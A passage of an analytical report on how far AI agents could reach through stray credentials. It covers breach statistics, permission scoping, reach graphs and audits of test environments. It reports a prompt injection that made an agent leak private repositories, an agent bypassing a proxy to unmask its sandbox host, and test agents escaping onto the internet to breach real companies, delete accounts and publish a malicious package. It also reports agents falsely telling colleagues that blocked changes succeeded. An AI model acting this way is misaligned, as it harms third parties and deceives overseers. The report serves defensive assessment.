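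Microsoft offers a feature that can restrict how applications and service accounts log in, as companies already do for employees. Neither of the two organizations that CISA's red team breached used it. According to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026), CISA says its red team has never seen an organization use it. Two organizations are a tiny sample, but CISA's statement covers all of the team's assessments, so this gap is probably common.

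### Getting in and spreading

Criminals' attacks provide a much larger sample. Verizon, which sells network and security services, collected data on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate attacks. They cover roughly the year to October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches and by abusing credentials in 13%.

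Stray credentials still matter when attackers first get in another way. GitGuardian quotes Verizon's full report as finding credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches. If that figure has the same base as the 13% of breaches that began with credential abuse, then in two thirds of the breaches involving credential abuse, attackers first exploited a flaw or tricked an employee, then used credentials to get further. The bases may differ slightly, because the 13% leaves out breaches that resulted from employees' errors or misuse.

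The fall in credential abuse as a way in, from 22% to 13%, is also partly due to a change in what Verizon counts. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* explains that Verizon began to count pretexting separately. In pretexting, an attacker deceives someone in a live conversation, for example by posing as the IT help desk. It accounted for 6% of entries. Adding all of it back would bring credential abuse to only 19%, so some of the decline is probably real. Google's figures also point to software flaws. Datadog quotes Google Cloud's estimate that attackers started 44.5% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2026 by exploiting one.

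The 39% is the more relevant number for an agent, because a company gives the agent an account and a computer, and an attacker has to break in to get that access. However, the figure does not estimate how often an agent would find something useful, because Verizon counts only successful attacks and the attackers were deliberately looking for credentials.

SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* cites Verizon data showing that 37% of organizations had a cloud infrastructure administrator account with multifactor authentication switched off. It also says that 4% of Active Directory user accounts had a password that had already leaked elsewhere, and that 6% of accounts reused passwords. SpyCloud sells protection against stolen passwords and chose the figures accordingly. Even so, a few percent matters in a company with thousands of accounts, especially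 if one of the affected accounts belongs to an administrator.

### Permissions given to agents

Companies are now adding agents to these systems, often with the same kinds of credentials. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis in which more than half of the open-source MCP servers relied on fixed keys or tokens. The analysis covers published software, not companies' installations, so if most companies use a few popular servers, the typical agent's situation could be much better or worse. The analysis also doesn't measure how much access each key grants. A fixed key can have narrow permissions, and a user can approve far too much access through OAuth. But a tool that accepts only a fixed key gives the user no easy way to grant less access for a small task than for a large one.

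In 2025, an attacker posted an issue (a public comment reporting a problem) with hidden instructions in a public GitHub repository. An agent read the issue, followed the instructions, and copied the contents of private repositories into a public code change. According to *Agent Authenticator*, the root cause was a single token that covered every repository the user could reach. If the token had covered only the public repository, the agent could not have exposed the private code, even by following the same instructions.

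Goel points out that a company-wide assistant can have more access than the people who use it. If the assistant runs under one powerful account, an employee who can't open a repository can ask the assistant to fetch the contents. Agents may also use broad tools when narrow ones would do. In one of Goel's test scenarios, the agent needed only to read and write files, but it used the command line in four of ten runs.

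A possible remedy is to give an agent new permissions for each task. Companies rarely do this for employees, because someone would have to decide which permissions each task requires. An agent usually receives its task as text, so software can read it and predict which permissions the agent will need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests how well this works.

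The test in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) used a fictional software company with six departments and 15 possible permissions, such as reading the database or sending external email. A language model wrote 600 task prompts in one call, without seeing the list of permissions. In a separate call, a language model labelled each prompt with the minimum permissions it needed. These labels provide the list of needed permissions, N, that real organizations lack. Human reviewers checked 60 of the prompts, and agreement with the labels was high, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that corrects for chance agreement) of 0.917 before the reviewers resolved disagreements and 0.967 afterwards.

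Noyan gave each permission a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk. An agent with all 15 permissions scores 31 points. A small language model, trained on 500 of the prompts, then predicted the permissions for the other 100:

| What limits the agent's permissions | Average points left per task | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 0% |
| Fixed limits for each department | 22.35 | 27.9% |
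| Department limits and task predictions | 4.85 | 84.4% |

The baseline for the 84.4% figure is an agent with every permission in the company, which is a very weak starting point. For companies that already limit permissions by department, the 78.3% reduction from the second row to the third is more relevant. It suggests that even sensible department limits leave an agent with several times the access a typical task needs, at least in this fictional company.

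However, removing a permission raises the score even when the agent needs that permission. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. In Noyan's test, 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a system fit for real use must withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. None of the versions met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model that Noyan tested for comparison, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary ones in 42%.

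The labels also limit what any predictor can achieve. A single permission, reading the database, accounted for 34% of the remaining risk-weighted excess. It covers both a harmless table of product names and customers' private records, so no prediction about it can separate the two. Noyan suggests splitting it by the sensitivity of the data. The PocketOS token, which the company wanted only for web domains, was too broad in the same way.

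Real tasks are probably harder to predict than the synthetic ones. The same process generated the training and test prompts, and Noyan revised the company's policy to fit the prompts better, which reduced the number of tasks that broke department limits from 46 to 3. No agent carried out any of the tasks. The dataset also assumes that a task's scope stays fixed, but an agent repairing a failed build may not know which systems it needs until it has read the error messages. Anyone who can alter the task description, for example by hiding instructions in a document, may be able to obtain more permissions.

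Task-based permissions also control only the credentials the company gives the agent, not a colleague's token in an old file on the same laptop. If the predictor wrongly withholds access to the package server, the agent gets a login error on a machine that may hold another working login. A company that tightens its agents' permissions without cleaning up the machines they run on could therefore give them more occasions to use a credential nobody meant them to have.

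## Estimating what one deployed agent could reach

Averages across many companies can't show what one particular agent could reach. A company can estimate this for its own agent in five steps:

1. List the permissions the agent starts with.
2. List the places those permissions let it read, such as folders, repositories, chat channels and build logs.
3. Look for secrets in those places and estimate how many are valid.
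4. Work out what each valid secret opens.
5. Add the newly opened places to the list and return to step 3, until a round adds nothing new.

The repetition is necessary because some secrets can be reached only by using others. A scan of the agent's own computer finds only the secrets from the first round.

### Starting permissions

The names of an agent's settings are a poor guide to its permissions. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as reading a credentials file, and checks which ones three coding agents could bring about in 13 configurations. OpenAI's Codex could bring about 597 of them in the modes that require a review of some actions, and all 599 in Full Access mode. The share that the model could bring about alone rose much more, from 53% to 100%.

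OpenCode, an open-source agent, has a Plan mode that blocks its main agent from using the ordinary file editor. The agent keeps the command line, which can change the same files, so Plan mode allowed the same 537 outcomes as the normal mode. Google's Gemini CLI removes the command line in its Plan mode, and only 76 outcomes remained. An estimate of reach should start from what the agent can do, including actions that need a user's approval, since users approve nearly every request.

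The company should check the agent's tokens in the same way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository. A common type of GitHub token gives that agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access.

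An estimate of what an agent could reach starts with the permissions it was granted, but stray credentials may let it reach more. *CreepScope* (2026) measures the permissions that agents keep after they stop needing them. It treats granted and reachable permissions as equal because its simulator has no stray credentials, but it notes that an evaluator of a real deployment must check for a difference between the two.

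### Reach as a graph

The five steps can be drawn as a graph. Each account, secret and system is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if control of the first gives access to the second. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) used a graph like this for machines, accounts and groups. If a path of arrows leads from one node to another, an attacker who controls the first can also take over the second.

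Let R₀ be the set of nodes the agent starts with. Each round adds the nodes one arrow away:

Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ ∪ N(Rₜ)

N(Rₜ) is the set of nodes that arrows from Rₜ lead to. The agent's reach is the set we have once a round adds no new nodes, called the closure of R₀. Chen, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) use the same kind of repetition in *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* to compute which computers an attacker could take over from one compromised computer.

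Take the failing build on the developer's laptop again, with the colleague's package-server token and the cloud key in the home folder. Suppose that an old backup in the cloud storage also contains the password to the production database. The graph has seven nodes:

| Round | Nodes added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer's account | The agent runs under it |
| 1 | Colleague's token, cloud key | Both are in the home folder |
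| 2 | Package server, cloud storage | The token opens the server and the key opens the storage |
| 3 | Database password | It is in the backup |
| 4 | Production database | The password opens it |
| 5 | None | No arrow leads to a new node |

The agent can reach all seven nodes, although a scan of the laptop would find only two secrets and would not reveal the database. If the company revokes the cloud key, the agent can still reach three useful nodes: the account, the token and the package server. If the company revokes the colleague's token instead, the agent can still reach the database.

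A real graph should have separate nodes for reading the storage and deleting it, because a key may permit only one of them. Read-only access is still a risk, though. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can disclose anything it can read, and in this example reading the backup is enough to get the password.

Some steps also have two requirements. If the database accepts logins only from production servers, the password alone isn't enough, and the agent's reach stops at six nodes. Its reach would grow again if the colleague's token could publish packages that those servers install automatically, because the agent could then run its own code on them. The token would then matter as much as the cloud key, although it had looked like the less serious of the two secrets on the laptop.

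### How far the paths go in real networks

Dunagan and colleagues applied their method to 2007 data from an organization with almost 200,000 machines. From 981 of 1,000 randomly chosen machines, an attacker could have taken over more than 1,000 others. Their software then suggested changes, such as removing administrator rights from very large groups. After ten rounds of these changes, an attacker could have taken over that many machines from only 41 of 1,000 starting machines.

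Powell (2019), in *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, got a much smaller result for a real Windows network. Counting only local administrator accounts, a machine led to 2.9 others on average, and two of the best-connected machines led to 80 each. When Powell added the credentials that administrators leave on a computer while they're logged in, the number of links from one machine to another rose from 8,747 to 547,334, even though only about 10% of machines had such credentials.

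The average was therefore small partly because of what Powell counted at first. An estimate that leaves out one type of credential can be far too low, even if that credential is on few machines. However, both studies assume an attacker who can steal credentials from every machine along the way. An agent repairing a build would rarely do this, so its practical reach is probably smaller.

Companies can use existing tools to build such a graph. Powell used BloodHound, which collects the accounts, groups and administrator rights on a Windows network. According to Security Boulevard (2025), it can now also import data from GitHub, the data platform Snowflake and Microsoft's SQL Server. Somebody still has to add the stray secrets, because a company's permission records don't show that a colleague's token is in the developer's home folder.

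### The chance that an agent uses a secret

The graph shows what an agent could do if it found and used everything. For a single secret, the chance of unauthorized access during a task is

P = f × v × s × w

Here *f* is the chance that the agent finds the secret, *v* the chance that the secret is valid, *s* the chance that it has sufficient permission for the action, and *w* the chance that the agent is willing to use it. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the formula is exact. It becomes an approximation when a company takes the factors from separate studies and assumes they are independent.

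Finding and willingness are probably not independent, since an agent that searches for another login is more likely to use one it finds. Finding and validity may also be correlated, because a key in a configuration file that software still uses is easier to find than one in old Git history and more likely to work. Either correlation would make the product of the separate averages too low. Willingness and validity are probably closer to independent, because an agent usually can't tell whether a key works until it tries it.

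Of the four factors, *s* has the least direct evidence. GitGuardian's risk models rate only about 10% of valid secrets as inherently low-impact, and Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had excess permissions. These figures suggest that a working key often permits something harmful, but they don't measure the chance that it permits a particular action, such as deleting the production database.

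Repeated tasks create a larger problem because they may not be independent. Suppose *f* is 20%, *v* is 12%, *s* is 50% and *w* is 10% (only the 12% comes from real data). The chance of unauthorized access per task is then 0.12%. If 1,000 tasks were independent, the chance of at least one unauthorized access would be 1 − 0.9988¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 70%. But if all the tasks run on one laptop with the same key, the key works for all of them or for none. There is a 6% chance that it works and has enough permission, and if it does, the agent will almost certainly use it at some point, so the chance of at least one unauthorized access is about 6%. Across many such laptops, the total number of incidents would be the same as if the tasks were independent, but nearly all of them would happen on the 6% with a usable key.

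The same problem arises when several paths lead to one system. *FASHION* (2019), a method for configuring networks more safely, multiplies the probabilities when a step needs two things and uses p + q − pq when either of two paths is enough. By the second formula, two keys that each have a 30% chance of opening the storage give a 51% chance that at least one works. But if the company always replaces both keys on the same day, they work or fail together, and the chance is still 30%. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) notes that most older measures of this kind ignore such dependencies.

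A company that doesn't know which secrets are valid can use a simulation to estimate the agent's reach. *D2M* (Freitas, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) used real login records but had no data on which credentials were on which machines, so it placed them at random. In its worst case, half of the machines held at least a local administrator's credentials and one in 20 held a domain administrator's. In its best case, the shares were one in eight and one in 80. A company can similarly draw at random which secrets are valid, compute the agent's reach, and repeat this thousands of times. If one secret is in five places, a single draw should decide whether all five copies work.

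### Ten internal repositories

Suppose an agent can read ten of a company's internal repositories. If each independently has a 32.2% chance of containing a secret, GitGuardian's figure for internal repositories, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.678¹⁰ ≈ 98%

To count only working secrets, the company could apply the 12% validity rate from the exposed GitLab servers. If each leaky repository holds exactly one secret, the chance that a given repository has a working one is 0.322 × 0.12, or 3.9%. The chance of finding at least one working secret is 1 − 0.961¹⁰, or about 33%, for ten repositories and about 98% for 100.

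The ten repositories are unlikely to be independent, because an agent usually works with one team's code and teams have different habits. If half of the teams had secrets in 60% of their repositories and the other half in 4.4%, the average would still be 32.2%, but the chance of at least one secret in ten repositories from a random team would fall from 98% to 68%.

Secrets also cluster within repositories. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) ran Gitleaks on open-source Android projects and flagged 829,580 possible secrets in 682 of them, including 151,610 in a single repository. Many were probably false alarms, which Gitleaks often raises. But GitGuardian's GitLab data also shows clustering, with 57,000 secrets in 7,871 leaky repositories, or about seven each. If each of the seven is valid independently of the others, the 33% rises to 88%, but if all seven work or fail together,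 it stays at 33%.

### One workstation

Data from the Shai-Hulud 2 malware allow a similar calculation for a single computer. GitGuardian found 3,760 distinct valid secrets on 6,943 machines, an average of 0.54 per machine. If each secret were on only one machine and the secrets were spread at random, about 42% of machines (1 − e^(−0.54)) would have at least one.

However, a few machines hold most of the secrets, which lowers the figure. If valid secrets are distributed in the same way as all secrets, the share of machines with at least one valid secret falls to about 30%. This estimate uses the midpoint of each band in GitGuardian's histogram and assumes 150 secrets on each machine with more than 100. If all the valid secrets were on the 405 machines in the top band, the share couldn't exceed 6%.

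Sharing has the opposite effect, because one valid secret may be on several machines. The 33,185 distinct secrets come to 4.8 per machine, but the histogram implies an average of at least 18, using the lowest number in each band. The histogram must therefore count some secrets more than once, either because they are on several machines or because it includes duplicates on the same machine.

If all of the difference came from sharing between machines, each secret would be on almost four machines on average. If valid secrets were shared that widely and spread at random, about 87% of machines would hold at least one. Some of the sharing would be an artefact, though, because the malware reused earlier victims' GitHub tokens. The 42% is therefore one value in a range from 6% to 87%, and the published totals don't show where in that range the true figure is.

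### Which measurements matter most

For the repositories, it's possible to change one input at a time and see how far the answer moves. The starting point is the 33% chance of a working secret in ten repositories:

| Input | Range tried | Chance of at least one working secret |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories the agent can read | 1 to 100 | 4% to 98% |
| Share of secrets that are valid | 2% to 47% | 6% to 81% |
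| Secrets in each leaky repository | 1 to 7 | 33% to 88% |
| Share of repositories with a secret | 5.6% to 32.2% | 7% to 33% |

The validity range runs from GitGuardian's figure for code-hosting credentials on GitLab servers to its figure for cloud credentials on those servers. In the bottom row, the range starts at the share for public repositories instead.

The number of repositories the agent can reach affects the estimate most. It is also the easiest input to get right, because the company can look it up. The company can also lower it by giving the agent a token that covers fewer repositories. With 1,000 repositories, the chance that the agent could find a working secret is above 99%, even if any one of the other inputs is at the low end of its range. At that point, it is more useful for the company to find out what the secrets open than to ask whether the agent could find one.

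An organization can replace nearly all the borrowed figures with its own. It can scan every place the agent can read, test the secrets where a harmless test exists, and query each service for the permissions of the valid ones. It should keep the results separate for each machine and repository, since an average hides the few with hundreds of secrets. It can roughly estimate *f* from the agent's logs, which show how often the agent opens files containing secrets during ordinary work, but it needs separate tests to measure willingness.

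The scan should also record which secrets appear in more than one place. The company can do this without collecting the secrets by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each secret. If the same database password is on 40 laptops, the graph should have one node for it with 40 arrows leading in, and changing that password closes all 40 paths.

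## Checking what existing test environments contain

The five steps for estimating an agent's reach in a company also work on a test environment. They should be easier there, because a designer chose nearly everything in it and could publish a list. Designers rarely do, so anyone who wants to know how realistic a test is has to piece the contents together from papers, blog posts and code. Nine things are worth recording:

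| What to record | How it changes the result |
|---|---|
| Number of secrets and the places they are in | If there are few, the agent seldom finds one, so the test understates reach and offers few chances to measure willingness |
| Share of secrets that work | If all of them work, the test overstates what a found secret is worth |
| Copies of each secret | If there is only one, the agent may miss a secret that it would meet repeatedly on a real machine |
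| Age of the secrets | If all are new, the agent never has to guess which ones have expired |
| Dead ends | Without them, the agent wastes no effort and makes few failed attempts that somebody could notice |
| Excess permissions | Without them, a misused credential does little damage |
| Unrelated data | Without it, nearly every file matters, which makes searching easier and may give the test away |
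| Active users | Without them, the agent can't ask for access, and nobody objects to what it does |
| Defenders | Without them, noisy attempts cost nothing, so the test overstates reach |

Some of these errors can cancel out. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of opening each file during a task. In the test environment, one file contains a key that always works, so the agent has a 5% chance of finding a working key. On a real laptop, the key might be in eight files, GitGuardian's (possibly too high) average for live secrets. If the agent opens each file independently, its chance of finding the key rises to 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. But if the key has only a 12% chance of being valid, the agent's chance of finding a working key is about 4%.

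The test's 5% is close to the right answer only because its shortage of copies offsets its excess of working keys. A designer who added seven copies but left the key always valid would get 34%, which is much further off. Making a test more realistic in one respect without checking the others is therefore risky.

### Five published environments

*SandboxBench*, part of the public Inspect Evals collection of model tests, has 15 challenges. In four of them, the agent must find planted credentials in environment variables, credential files, database settings, or the service from which a cloud server gets its own credentials. The agent passes if its output contains at least two of the planted strings, and it doesn't have to use them. The strings are visibly fake, with one ending in "EXAMPLE" and another containing the words "test" and "fake". These four challenges therefore measure how well an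 agent searches when told to, but not what a found secret would open or whether the agent would use it unasked.

Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro passed three of the four challenges with hints in the prompt. It failed the cloud challenge because the container didn't have the cloud service it was meant to test. Checking what the environment contained would have revealed this before anyone counted the result as a failure by the model.

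The Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes put secrets into more ordinary work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 tasks, such as preparing handover emails for new employees or copying a build configuration from a private repository to a public one. The outgoing employees' files contain personal passwords and an API key, and the build configuration contains deployment tokens and private keys. The designers deliberately left in material unrelated to the task, such as a code repository's other files and history.

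The agent has to read the files that contain these secrets, so it is almost certain to see them. The tasks test whether it passes the secrets on to the wrong people, not whether it logs in with them, so an agent could score perfectly and still use a colleague's token to repair a build.

Descriptions of the other environments give more detail about attack routes than about secrets. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, only six of which are weak credentials, and eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. Of these machines, 43 are on the intended attack routes and the other 113 (72%) are decoys. Because of the decoys, agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, completed 32% of the network tasks on average, and 46% when given hints that included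 specific weaknesses and the locations of some leaked credentials.

Liu and colleagues list the techniques each of the eight networks requires, and only two of the lists include credential discovery. The lists probably understate how much credentials matter. In a network listed as requiring neither finding nor reusing credentials, GPT-5.5 took a website administrator's login from a database and later reused an SSH key (a private key for logging in to other machines). The networks also leave out Windows domain attacks and the abuse of cloud permissions, which gave CISA's red team most of its access at the government body and the water utility.

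AISI's 32-step range is called "The Last Ones", and a second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on industrial control systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes both as "small, undefended enterprise networks". In both, the agent starts with access to the network, and AISI arranges the weaknesses in a sequence of steps. The security company SpecterOps helped design and build the ranges. According to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps' scenarios have "known completion paths" and use attack paths from work for real clients, so the individual steps are probably realistic. But AISI's posts about the ranges don't give the number of accounts, secrets or decoys around the path, which determines how hard the path is to find.

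In the simulated company Era by Eon, the agent can already read everything, so it needs no stray credential to look around. Era is a commercial product that generates a company's records and imitates 74 business products. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses ten of these, including Slack, Salesforce and Amazon Web Services. The agent can also attempt any change, but a gateway blocks the change and records the attempt. The designers planted mostly false information in this company, such as Slack messages claiming that someone had reopened a solved support ticket.

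Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation, most often a false claim. Typically, the gateway rejected a change and the model told a customer or colleague that the change had gone through. This is a failing, because the model had received an error showing that nothing changed. But in a company whose systems accepted the change, the same message would have been true, so the 40% rate depends partly on how often the gateway rejects changes.

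The table shows what the published descriptions contain. The AISI column covers The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and the SandboxBench column covers only the four credential challenges.

| | SandboxBench | AgentCyberRange | AISI ranges | Era by Eon | Singapore and Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets and places | Four kinds of place, no total | No total | Not stated | None described | Files, tickets, code and build settings, no total |
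| Share that work | Use not tested | Some work, share not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Copies and age | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dead ends | Not stated | 113 of 156 machines | Not stated | Planted false records | Not stated |
| Excess permissions | Administrator rights in a published run | No Windows domain or cloud permission attacks | Not stated | Agent can read everything | Access to more data than the task needs |
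| Unrelated data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A whole company's records | Other files and history |
| Active users | None described | None described | Not part of the test | Simulated in one task | Simulated in every task |
| Defenders | None described | Simulated in some networks | None | None described | None described |

An environment marked "Not stated" may still have some. The Last Ones, for example, may contain dozens of expired passwords that AISI had no reason to mention. But without those numbers, nobody can compare a range with the measurements of real organizations. None of the five descriptions gives the total number of secrets, the share that work, or the number of copies, which are the most important figures. Designers could publish these counts without giving away any answers. Sadon and colleagues keep their task requests and planted texts secret so that nobody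 can use them to beat the benchmark, and a count would reveal neither.

### Clues and background disorder

A planted clue is a secret that the intended solution needs. Background disorder is everything else the agent could find, most of which is no use to it. A designer can tell which kind a secret is by removing it and checking whether the intended solution still works.

In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the agent must break into a company wiki, find a login there for the code server, use it to read another program's source code, and exploit a flaw in that program. No agent solved this task. After breaking into the wiki, the agents didn't search it systematically for credentials.

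A real wiki might contain the same login and many others that have expired or open something irrelevant. When GitHub scanned its own repositories, it found about nine inactive test secrets for each one that needed work. If only one of ten secrets is useful, an agent that tries them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average to find it, compared with one attempt in a range that contains only the clue. The extra attempts take time, and a defender could notice each failed login, so a range with only clues makes found credentials look more useful to an attacker than they are.

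Clues also can't measure whether an agent is willing to use secrets it shouldn't, since using the clues is the right answer. Measuring that requires secrets that the agent has no legitimate reason to use, and at least some of them must work.

AISI has since built a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and "no deliberately planted route to compromise", which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes and costing about $50 in computing.

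The strongest models evidently no longer need a designer to plant a route for them. It is less clear how much we can infer from this about an ordinary company. Thesis9 also reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which makes it harder to tell how secure the network would otherwise have been. And a network without a planted route can still be much tidier than a real one, with few old keys and no forgotten accounts.

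### Why designers keep environments clean

Reproducibility, the most common argument for a clean environment, only requires the environment to be the same each time. Era's generator always produces the same company, with the same identifiers, from the same settings, and it could presumably place 500 expired keys just as consistently. Resetting everything between runs matters more than tidiness. In its incident report on a July 2026 test, AISI says that agents in later runs found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left on the public internet.

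Sharing a task list doesn't guarantee reproducibility either. The Singapore and Korean institutes each built their own version of all 12 tasks. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model met every correctness criterion in 58% of runs in Singapore's version and 35% in Korea's. The agents' software also differed, so the contents of the environments don't explain the whole gap. But designers who want others to reproduce their results need to share the environment itself.

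Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, suggests that good cyber ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. AgentCyberRange took six senior security experts to build. Software can generate ranges with less labor by combining weaknesses from a list, but Ghanem notes that it is hard to make the parts of these ranges fit together coherently, for example by including a document in one part of the network that reveals how another part works.

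However, some kinds of disorder take much more work to add than others. A working credential needs an account, a service behind it and a realistic set of permissions. An expired one needs only a line in a file, and most stray secrets in the real measurements either didn't work or couldn't be tested. A script could add hundreds of expired secrets in an afternoon, so the effort involved can explain why a test has few working credentials but not why it has no expired ones.

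Designers also want each task to have a known solution, since otherwise they can't tell whether the agent failed or the task was impossible. AISI learned that this also matters for safety, because some prompts in the July test wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks may push models towards breaking the rules.

That is a good reason to check that at least one solution works, but not to remove everything else. The agents in Liu and colleagues' test found real flaws that weren't on the benchmark's list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic checks may miss other valid attack paths. In a test of willingness, the designer should check that a solution works without the stray secret. For the failing build, that solution could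 be switching to a public version of the package or reporting the expired login.

Safety is the hardest reason to dismiss. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing its test designs, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But the danger comes mainly from connections to the outside world and from credentials that work there. A made-up password for a simulated database adds little risk if the agent can't reach anything else. Baek and colleagues used a real Slack workspace because Slack is difficult to imitate. That workspace is probably riskier than any fake secret in their files, since real people can see what the agent posts there.

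### What AISI left in its own sandbox

Even a test environment with no planted secrets has some disorder, because it runs on a real organization's computers. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and asked it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. The researchers had blocked all connections out of the sandbox except internal ones to language models.

The agent found out AISI's name, the full name of the employee who was running the agent, which cloud provider and hardware AISI was using, and how AISI routes and authenticates requests to language models. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned (trained further for particular purposes). The agent used these names to reconstruct an accurate timeline of AISI's research.

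After each round, the researchers tried to close the gaps, but the agent found other ways to get the same information. At one stage they gave it dummy keys and added a proxy, an intermediary server meant to hide AISI's addresses. The agent bypassed the proxy and identified AISI again.

The researchers told OpenClaw to investigate, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent with an ordinary task would do this. It does show that removing secrets isn't enough to make a sandbox clean. An agent that only needs to run one model doesn't need the names of a thousand others, but the connection provided them. Companies give their own software the same kind of excess permission. This permission was also real, and it revealed AISI's actual work.

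AISI also had several advanced models look for weaknesses in its research platform, and all of the models found problems worth fixing. AISI reports that one problem was a misconfiguration that took five steps to exploit, and that a routine review would probably have missed it. If a test runs on a platform like that, the agent may be able to reach beyond the simulated company into the real organization hosting the test.

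A designer can look for such leftovers by comparing two lists. The first records everything the designer deliberately put in the environment. Sadon and colleagues already keep a similar record for each run, including the settings, the prompts, the planted records and a fingerprint of the company's data. The second list contains whatever a secret scanner finds in the finished environment, plus whatever an agent finds when given the same instruction that OpenClaw received. Anything only on the second list got there by accident, and the designer should remove it before the test or report it with the results.

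## What agents reached when tests touched the real internet

A test environment can also contain a leftover route to the internet. In 2026, agents in several security tests got out this way and broke into the systems of real organizations. The testers believed these environments were sealed off, but a wrong setting left a way out of Anthropic's, and agents exploited software flaws to get out of OpenAI's. (AISI's July incident was different because AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes.)

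Because none of these organizations had prepared for a test, the agents found the passwords, settings and permissions the owners really used. The incidents are therefore accidental evidence of how well real organizations look after their credentials.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the company found in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, adds a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by one outside partner, Irregular. In its prompts, Anthropic incorrectly told the models that they had no internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits. The incidents spanned seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

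| Model | Runs | What lay open | What the model reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Basic weaknesses in a company's web application | Application and infrastructure credentials, and a database with several hundred rows of real data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Working credentials on a security company's malware scanner | The company's live database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Credentials on an exposed debug page, and a well-known type of software flaw | One company's application and files |
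| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | A password in a file | Administrator access to a machine, more credentials, and one person's personal information |

For the July incidents, Anthropic also mentions weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints (addresses that accept requests without a login). It doesn't say which company had which weakness, but it says the models neither found nor needed any complex vulnerabilities.

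Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because Irregular had given its fictional company nearly the same name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the fictional company's chat application without finding the flag. It then came across the real company and, about 45 actions later, had downloaded every user's email address. It went on to read chat histories and delete a user's account.

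In that run, the real company was much easier to break into than the simulated one, although AISI warns that its own ranges are easier targets than real networks. The model found the company by its name, so it didn't pick an easy target from a long list. But one company is weak evidence about the average company, and Anthropic would have had no break-in to report if this one had been secure.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it in less than an hour. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check whether they are harmful. These systems were therefore sandboxes too, yet one of them contained a credential for a live database, which shouldn't be kept where suspicious software runs.

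One in 15 is about 7%, but with so few systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 32%. It also isn't an estimate for ordinary computers, because security companies expect malicious packages on the machines in this sample and so have more reason than most to keep credentials off them. GitGuardian's data on the machines that Shai-Hulud 2 infected are a better guide to what a malicious package could collect from developers and build systems.

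The early version of Opus 4.6 faced a situation more like the failing build. It had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving the target the same network address as another machine. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It then searched more widely and got into an outside party's machine, where it found the file with the password. With administrator access, it collected more credentials, the same repeated process as in the five steps for estimating reach.

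The file resembles the one that CISA's red team found at the water utility. The red team was trying to take over the whole network and Opus 4.6 was looking for a flag that wasn't there, but in both cases an ordinary lapse gave the intruder much more access.

### Exposed tokens and software flaws at Hugging Face

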